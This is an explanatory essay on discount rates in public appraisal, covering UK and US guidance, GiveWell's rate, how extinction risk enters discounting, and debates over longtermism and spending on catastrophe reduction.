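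How convincing this is depends on what the economists disagreed about. In *Positively Gamma Discounting* (2015), Freeman and Groom pointed out that if the experts are all estimating the same fact, a large sample should leave much less uncertainty than the spread of their answers suggests. If 2,160 people made independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, their average would be accurate to within about a tenth of a percentage point, and the rate would hardly decline over time. Their errors are surely not independent, since economists read the same papers. If they disagree about ethics, averaging the discount factors is more like a vote in which those who favor low rates have nearly all the influence over the rate for the distant future, and an economist who is sure of 7% has no obvious reason to accept the result.

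If the candidate rates are possible returns on investment, averaging future values makes the rate rise with time, whereas averaging present values makes it fall. After a century, £1 grows to £2.70 at 1% and to about £1,100 at 7%. The average is £550, which corresponds to a rate of 6.3%. Gollier and Weitzman (2010), in *How should the distant future be discounted when discount rates are uncertain?*, showed that the two methods agree once each outcome is weighted by how much an extra pound would matter in it. The correct rate then declines over time towards its lowest possible value.

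Uncertainty about growth makes the discount rate decline over time, even without disagreement over ethics. For example, a planner with δ = 0.5% and η = 1.25 might think consumption will grow forever at either 0.5% or 2.5% a year, with equal probability. The Ramsey rule gives about 1.1% in the slow-growing world and 3.6% in the fast-growing one. The forward rate starts at their average, 2.4%, and falls to 1.3% after a century. Most of the expected benefit of an extra pound in 2126 comes from the slow-growing world, where people are poorer, so that world dominates the average.

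Uncertainty about growth makes the discount rate decline over time only if the uncertainty lasts. If good and bad years alternate at random, they largely cancel out, and the rate is slightly lower at every date but does not decline. Freeman and Groom found that ordinary fluctuations in British consumption between 1830 and 2025 were too small and short-lived to produce much of a decline. They found that uncertainty about which long-term growth regime the country will be in produced a decline of about 0.75 percentage points over a hundred years and little more after that.

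A declining schedule can lead planners to reverse their decisions, like the person with the £105. If a government restarts the schedule at every appraisal, the rate applied to a given year rises as that year gets closer. Reversing a decision is reasonable if the government has since learned something about growth, but not if the only change is that time has passed.

### The United Kingdom

The UK adopted declining rates in 2003, and many other governments followed. The UK also stopped basing its rate on the returns available to private investors and used the Ramsey rule instead. Its headline rate was 3.5%, made up of 0.5% for δ, 1 × 2% for the wealth effect, and 1% for "catastrophic risk", which people often read as a chance of extinction. According to HM Treasury, the rate fell to 3.0% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that, and from 2018 appraisals stopped at 125 years.

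Freeman and Groom proposed these changes in June 2026:

| Component | Old guidance | Review's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Elasticity of marginal utility (η) | 1 | 1.25 |
| Growth (g) | 2% | 1.5% |
| Rare economic disasters | none | −0.5% |
| Rate before the risk term | 2.5% | 1.875%, set at 2% |
| Risk term | 1% | 1% |
| Headline rate | 3.5% | 3.0% |
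| Years 31 to 75 | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Years 76 to 125 | 2.5% | 2.25% |

The lower growth forecast contributes little to the cut because raising η almost cancels it, and the wealth effect falls only from 2% to 1.875%. The overall rate also comes to 1.875%, and rounding it up to 2% reverses that small reduction, so the net half-point cut equals the new allowance for rare disasters. This allowance lowers the rate on the reasoning that a small chance of a severe slump makes it worth setting more aside. Freeman and Groom settled on 2% after comparing their 1.875% with the survey answers, other countries' guidance and the yields on inflation-linked government bonds, which were slightly above 2% at most of the longer maturities.

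The risk term stays at 1%, but its meaning changes. Most public projects bring the largest benefits when the economy is doing well and people need them least, so Freeman and Groom treat the 1% as a premium for that risk. It is a compromise between the roughly 0.5% that their welfare model supports and their estimate of 1.9% from financial markets.

Other projects pay off most in the worst times, such as preparations for a pandemic or defences against a major terrorist attack. For these, Freeman and Groom recommended a risk term of −0.5%, which gives a discount rate that starts at 1.5% and falls to 1.0% from year 31 and 0.75% from year 76. A £1 million benefit in 100 years is worth about £51,000 on the old schedule, £78,000 on the recommended standard schedule and £339,000 on the schedule for these projects. Removing the 0.5% for pure time preference from the standard schedule would raise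 its figure by only about 63%, to £127,000. The treatment of risk can therefore matter more than δ for a project that protects society from disaster.

The review also recommended that the Treasury, which tested very long-term projects with both δ = 0.5% and δ = 0, drop the δ = 0 test. Officials would instead publish the undiscounted benefits for each period and discuss fairness between generations separately. For effects more than 125 years away, Freeman and Groom would stop using the standard rates and analyse welfare directly, because over such long periods a small error in the rate causes a very large error in the valuation.

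Much less than this has clearly become policy. The Treasury announced in September that it would lower the rate (Reuters, *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment*, 2026). On 28 October it published its response to the review and changed the discounting rules in the Green Book. The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, reported that the headline rate had fallen from 3.5% to 3% and that the government would review it every five years. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part. York's announcement doesn't list them, so the totals don't show whether the government adopted the new long-horizon schedule or the 1.5% rate for social insurance.

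Departments also have to update their own guidance. The Department for Transport's *TAG data book* (2018), which supplies the standard values for appraising roads and railways, listed the discount rate among the changes expected in December 2026.

### The United States

American guidance has relied on market returns and has never set an explicit δ. In 2003, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal regulation, told agencies in Circular A-4 to assess major rules at both 3% and 7%. The 3% rate came from the long-run real return on government bonds and represented how people trade present for future consumption. The 7% rate was the average pre-tax return on private capital and was meant for rules that mainly displace investment. If a rule had important effects on future generations, agencies could also assess it at a lower positive rate.

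The two rates often lead to opposite conclusions. A $1 million benefit in a hundred years is worth about $52,000 today at 3% and $1,150 at 7%, so a rule that costs $10,000 today and secures that benefit would pass only at the 3% rate.

The Biden administration replaced the 3% and 7% rates with a single rate of 2% in November 2023, mainly because real bond yields had fallen over the previous decades. That made the same benefit worth $138,000. The new circular dealt with displaced investment by adjusting the costs and benefits themselves, and it let the rate decline for distant effects. On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 one. Real interest rates had not returned to their levels of the 1980s and 1990s, so the reversal is hard to justify on the descriptive approach that the 2003 circular used.

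### GiveWell

GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities by estimating how much good they do per dollar, uses a discount rate of 4%, none of which is pure time preference. In the breakdown GiveWell published in 2020, 1.7 percentage points come from rising consumption, and 1.4 from the chance that events such as political upheaval or economic change will prevent the expected benefits. The other 0.9 points cover non-monetary gains that build on themselves, since someone who is better nourished or less stressed today may do better for years afterwards.

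The rate matters most for programmes such as deworming, where much of the estimated benefit is higher earnings decades after treatment. At 4%, a gain in 40 years counts for 21% of the same gain now, while at the 1.7% for rising consumption alone it would count for 51%. GiveWell's allowance for uncertainty is a constant 1.4% a year, which is the shortcut that Cowen and Parfit criticised. This probably does little harm over one working life, but over four centuries it would reduce a benefit to less than half a per cent of its value.

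## Extinction risk and the value of the long-term future

GiveWell's 1.4% allows for the chance that one programme's benefits never arrive. The equivalent risk for humanity as a whole is extinction, since a benefit in the year 3000 is worth nothing if nobody is alive to enjoy it. Stern discounted welfare at 0.1% a year, solely because of this risk.

### A probability that works like a discount rate

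Suppose humanity faces the same small probability of extinction, h, every year. The chance that it still exists after t years is e^(−ht), so expected welfare in year t is e^(−ht) times what it would be if survival were certain. Pure time preference multiplies this by e^(−δt), giving a combined discount factor of e^(−(δ+h)t). An h of 0.1% therefore has the same effect on the discount factor as a δ of 0.1%. But h is a probability, so better evidence about asteroids or engineered viruses could show that an estimate of it is too high or too low, which such evidence could not do for δ.

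If welfare stays at today's yearly level for as long as humanity lasts, the expected future is worth 1/(δ+h) years of present welfare. The table shows this for four values of h. The lowest is based on the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's view, cited in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, that Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. The 0.7% value corresponds to the astronomer Martin Rees's suggestion in 2003 that civilisation had about even odds of surviving the century, though a collapse of civilisation need not mean extinction.

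| Yearly hazard (h) | Chance of extinction within a century | Expected future if δ = 0 | Expected future if δ = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (Ng, at most) | 1% | 10,000 years | 66 years |
| 0.1% (Stern) | 9.5% | 1,000 years | 62.5 years |
| 0.7% (Rees) | 50% | 143 years | 45 years |
| 1% (old UK figure) | 63% | 100 years | 40 years |

With δ at zero, nearly everything depends on h. With δ at 1.5%, a hundredfold cut in the hazard adds only 26 years.

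If taken literally, the UK's old rate of 1% a year for "catastrophic risk" would make extinction within a century more likely than not. It came from a 1992 estimate of the perceived risk of the end of mankind. A 1995 background paper then observed that dividing yearly UK deaths by the population gives about the same figure. The UK government's technical annexes, published with the 2026 review, call this similarity misleading. With a 1% death rate, one person in a hundred dies each year and others are born, whereas extinction leaves nobody alive.

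The annexes illustrate the mistake of discounting by the death rate with two societies that are equally well off at every date. In one, everyone dies at 65 and a newborn immediately replaces them. In the other, this happens at 70. The death rates are about 1.5% and 1.4%, so a planner who discounted at these rates would value the first society's future less, even though it contains as much welfare as the second's.

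Adding h to the discount rate also treats h as something nobody can change. Suppose a programme permanently halves an annual hazard of 0.1%. With δ = 0, the expected future doubles from 1,000 years to 2,000, but a planner who has fixed 0.1% in the discount rate records no benefit. Freeman and Groom therefore recommend modelling a hazard directly if policy can affect it, if it changes over time, or if it tends to rise when the economy does badly. They also leave extinction out of their estimate of δ. One respondent to their survey said Stern's 0.1% seemed "sort of pulled out of thin air".

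### The longtermist argument

Longtermists hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, defend a stronger claim. In the most important decisions people face today, they argue, the best options are close to the best for the far future, and do much more good there than in the next century or so. Their main argument, which has precedents in work by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Nick Beckstead, goes roughly like this:

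- The future could contain an enormous number of lives.
- Those lives will be good on average, and it is better if more good lives exist.
- Welfare counts equally whenever it occurs, so δ = 0.
- Extinction is permanent and survival could last a very long time, so the benefits of preventing extinction do not fade away.
- People today can lower the chance of extinction at a reasonable cost.

Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of expected future lives is at least 10²⁴, because even a tiny chance of settling other star systems raises the average so much. They also try the argument with 10¹⁸, and with 10¹⁴ for readers who want to ignore space travel and digital minds. The last figure equals ten billion lives a century for a million years.

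Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, had already used numbers on this scale. If each of the 10¹³ stars in our supercluster could support ten billion people, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for every second of delay in settling them. Bostrom still concluded that reducing existential risk matters far more than settling the stars sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, so starting a little late loses almost nothing compared with never starting. He calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

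Bostrom assumed no time discounting, but added that "some degree" of it would not change the conclusion. His figure holds only if the discount rate is very small. At an annual rate of δ, a delay of D years multiplies the value of everything that follows by e^(−δD). With δ = 0.1%, a 1% better chance of reaching that future therefore justifies a delay of only about ten years.

Many later writers use the risk estimates from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six, including about 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and one in ten thousand from natural causes such as asteroids. According to *The discount rate is not zero*, Ord proposes discounting the future only by the "catastrophe rate".

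Greaves and MacAskill compare efforts to reduce these risks against a benchmark of antimalarial bednets, which save about 0.025 lives per $100. They estimate that spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce the 1-in-22,000 chance of an extinction-level pandemic this century by 1%. This would save 200 expected lives per $100 if the future holds 10¹⁸ people, but only 0.02 if it holds 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than bednets save. They have no hard data for AI, but judge that $1 billion of well-targeted work would lower existential risk by at least 0.001 percentage points, which would save at least 100 expected lives per $100 even with 10¹⁴ future people.

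These results depend on a long future as well as a zero δ. At ten billion lives a century, Stern's hazard rate gives only 10¹¹ expected future lives. The AI work would then save 0.1 lives per $100, still four times as many as bednets, while the pandemic spending would save less than a thousandth as many as bednets. Adding a δ of 1.5% cuts the AI figure to about 0.006, a quarter of the bednet figure.

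The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper reaches 10¹⁴ lives differently, by assuming a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts another billion years. At Stern's hazard of 0.1% a year, held constant, that chance would be e^(−1,000,000), or effectively zero. So anyone who expects such a long future must think the hazard is already far lower or will become so.

Other critics reject the idea that it is better for more good lives to exist. If they are right, extinction is bad mainly for the people it kills. In *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden accept that idea and a zero δ, but dispute the population forecasts. Parfit had argued that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99%, because only the first would end all future generations. His argument assumes that the population would eventually recover from the smaller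 war. If it never did, that war would also make future generations 99% smaller than they would otherwise have been.

### Thorstad's challenge

Many longtermists think existential risk is high and conclude that reducing it has astronomical value. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues, without discounting later welfare, that high risk weakens that conclusion.

Suppose each century that humanity survives has value v, and every century carries the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is

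v(1−r) + v(1−r)² + v(1−r)³ + … = v(1−r)/r

At r = 20% this is 4v, or four centuries' worth. Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1−f)r, and leave later risks alone. The chance of getting through this century rises from 1−r to 1−(1−f)r, and the future is worth what it was before if we do get through. The gain is

v[1−(1−f)r]/r − v(1−r)/r = fv

and r has cancelled out. With r = 20% and f = 50%, this century's risk falls to 10% and the value of the future rises from 4v to 4.5v. With r = 2%, the same halving raises it from 49v to 49.5v. A higher risk makes halving it more likely to save humanity, but it also shortens the future that humanity would go on to have, and the two effects exactly offset each other.

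Even eliminating this century's risk would therefore gain no more than v. If a century contains ten billion lives, cutting the risk by a trillionth would gain about a hundredth of a life, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good. Still, half a century of welfare for the human race is an enormous benefit. He accepts that reducing existential risk may be well worth paying for and denies only that its value is astronomical.

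More generous assumptions help less than one might expect. If we could halve the risk in this century and every future one, the gain at r = 20% would be 5v. If the value of a century rose by v each time, so that the tenth from now was worth 10v, halving this century's risk would gain 2.5v at r = 20% but 250v at r = 0.2%. People who think the risk is low would then have much more reason to reduce it than people who think it is high.

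Thorstad points out that opponents of longtermism could rely on high extinction risk instead of the disputed appeal to pure time preference. But his cancellation holds only if δ = 0. With a δ of 1.5%, each century counts 22% as much as the one before. Halving this century's risk then gains about 0.027v at r = 20% and 0.003v at r = 2%. An impatient planner has less reason to act than a patient one at either level of risk, but has more reason to act when the risk is high than when it is low.

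### Will the danger pass?

The best reply is that risk may be high now and fall sharply later, a view known as the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose risk stays at r for N centuries, including this one, and then drops for good to q. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f now gains

fv[1−(1−r)^N] + f·r(1−r)^(N−1) · v(1−q)/q

The first term is never more than v. The second can be huge, because it contains the long safe period that humanity might reach. With r = 20% and f = 50%, the gains are:

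| Later risk per century (q) | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8v | 1.8v | 0.5v |
| 0.1% | 80v | 14v | 0.5v |
| 0.01% | 800v | 135v | 0.5v |

The value can therefore be astronomical, but only if the danger is short and the safety afterwards nearly complete. A later risk of 0.01% a century is Ord's estimate for natural causes alone, so the bottom row assumes that the risks people create for themselves almost vanish. (Thorstad's text gives 160 centuries as the gain from a 10% cut with two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%. His own formula and table give 16.)

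Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk. Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but neither explained how wisdom would cut the risk by a factor of hundreds. Greater unity between countries would help somewhat. But India and China each already have over 15% of the world's people, so acting for everyone rather than only their own citizens would multiply what is at stake for them by less than seven.

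Leopold Aschenbrenner offered a more precise argument, using an economic model in which consumption creates risk and spending on safety reduces it. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose by dying, so they should move labour and research into safety. Under a range of assumptions, risk rises and then falls towards zero. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he objects that the gravest risks come more from new technology than from consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards Earth. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, which is doubtful when each country would rather leave the cost to others.

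Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes. But those risks are a tiny part of Ord's estimate of total risk, and a few colonies on Mars would be poor protection against a hostile superintelligence. Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI might end the danger, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of one agent able to manage the risks. This is a large omission, since Ord attributes more than half of this century's risk to AI.

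Thorstad's doubts are good reasons not to be confident that the danger will pass, but the longtermist argument needs only a small probability that it will. Someone who gives a 10% chance to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01% gets an expected gain of about 80v from halving this century's risk. Nearly all of that gain comes from a scenario they think is probably false. Whether to act on such a calculation is a separate dispute about small probabilities and large stakes.

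### The paradox of doom

Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similarly awkward conclusion in *The Paradox of Doom*, which models how extinction risk affects people's patience. Each year, a person has a chance m of dying and humanity has a chance h of extinction. There is no pure time preference. A selfish person multiplies welfare by (1−h)(1−m) for each year of delay, because either event would end their life. Someone who cares about their whole family line multiplies it by (1−h)(1−m)(1+b), where b is the birth rate. If births exactly replace deaths, this factor reduces to 1−h.

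With m = 1% and h = 0.1%, the selfish person discounts at about 1.1% a year and the family-minded one at 0.1%. Growiec and Prettner also consider a "selfish gene", which loses about half of itself each time it passes to a child. If that halves the value of births, the rate is about 0.6%. In the model, children can make up for ordinary deaths but nothing makes up for extinction, so a rise in h makes every kind of person less patient. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who take extinction more seriously will have less incentive to invest in avoiding it, which would make extinction even more likely.

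They allow one exception, which is when people believe that a particular measure will lower the risk. But nearly everyone who proposes spending money to prevent extinction believes that. The model treats h, the annual risk of extinction, as fixed and doesn't include spending to reduce it, so it shows that this risk makes ordinary long-term investments less attractive. Among preventive measures, it applies most clearly to those that take a long time to work. If h is 1%, there is only a 61% chance that anyone will be alive to benefit from a safeguard that starts working in fifty years.

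### Reducing the risk at ordinary discount rates

In *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, Ord sets out to identify comparisons that come out the same whatever the value of δ. For example, a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a permanent 1% loss of welfare both reduce expected welfare by 1% at every future date, so they are equally bad at any discount rate. Most government decisions do depend on the discount rate, because they weigh present costs against future safety. Even so, one can make a strong case for reducing existential risk based on the interests of people already alive.

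In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the methods that American agencies use for road safety and pollution to a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. The package includes better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut at least 0.1 percentage points from the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people.

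Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that all the costs come immediately and all the benefits come after ten years. Discounted at 7%, the benefit is still $646 billion. About 80% of it goes to Americans who are already alive.

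The discount rate matters little here because the benefits arrive within a decade. The estimated 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk matters much more, and Shulman and Thornley support it mainly by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. Many people would struggle to answer. But using Ord's estimates, Shulman and Thornley put the total risk over the decade at about 1.85%, and the package would break even if it removed a thirtieth of that risk.

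The economist Charles Jones asks how much a generation that cared only about itself would spend on the risk from AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of around 0.3%. In his model, people face a single risk of extinction at the end of a ten-year period and can lower it by consuming less until then. If s is the share of income they should spend, then

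s/(1−s) = effectiveness of spending × size of the risk × value of remaining life

Here effectiveness is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the last term is measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption. Even with an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

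Jones's main calculation assumes that spending is more effective. In it, spending could eliminate at most half of a 1% risk, and a full year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the best amount would be zero. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

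All these results exclude future generations and include a discount rate of about 1% a year. Raising that rate to 3% over the ten-year wait, with the value of a life unchanged, would reduce the value of the lives at stake by less than a fifth. Counting one future generation as large as the present one has a bigger effect, raising the best share from 15.8% to 29.5%.

The choice of δ matters much more for how far a government should go beyond this. Shulman and Thornley worry that the longtermist argument could justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk. They imagine a government building underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation, and cutting pensions and medical care to pay for them. Voters would not keep that government in office. Shulman and Thornley think governments that followed ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost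 as much, and that they should fund extras such as refuges when the public is willing to pay.

A refuge is hard to justify without a zero δ. It might save only a few thousand of the people alive today, and most of its value lies in the generations that could descend from them. If welfare stayed at its present level forever, a δ of 1% a year would put 95% of the future's value in the first three centuries, and rebuilding civilisation could take longer than that.
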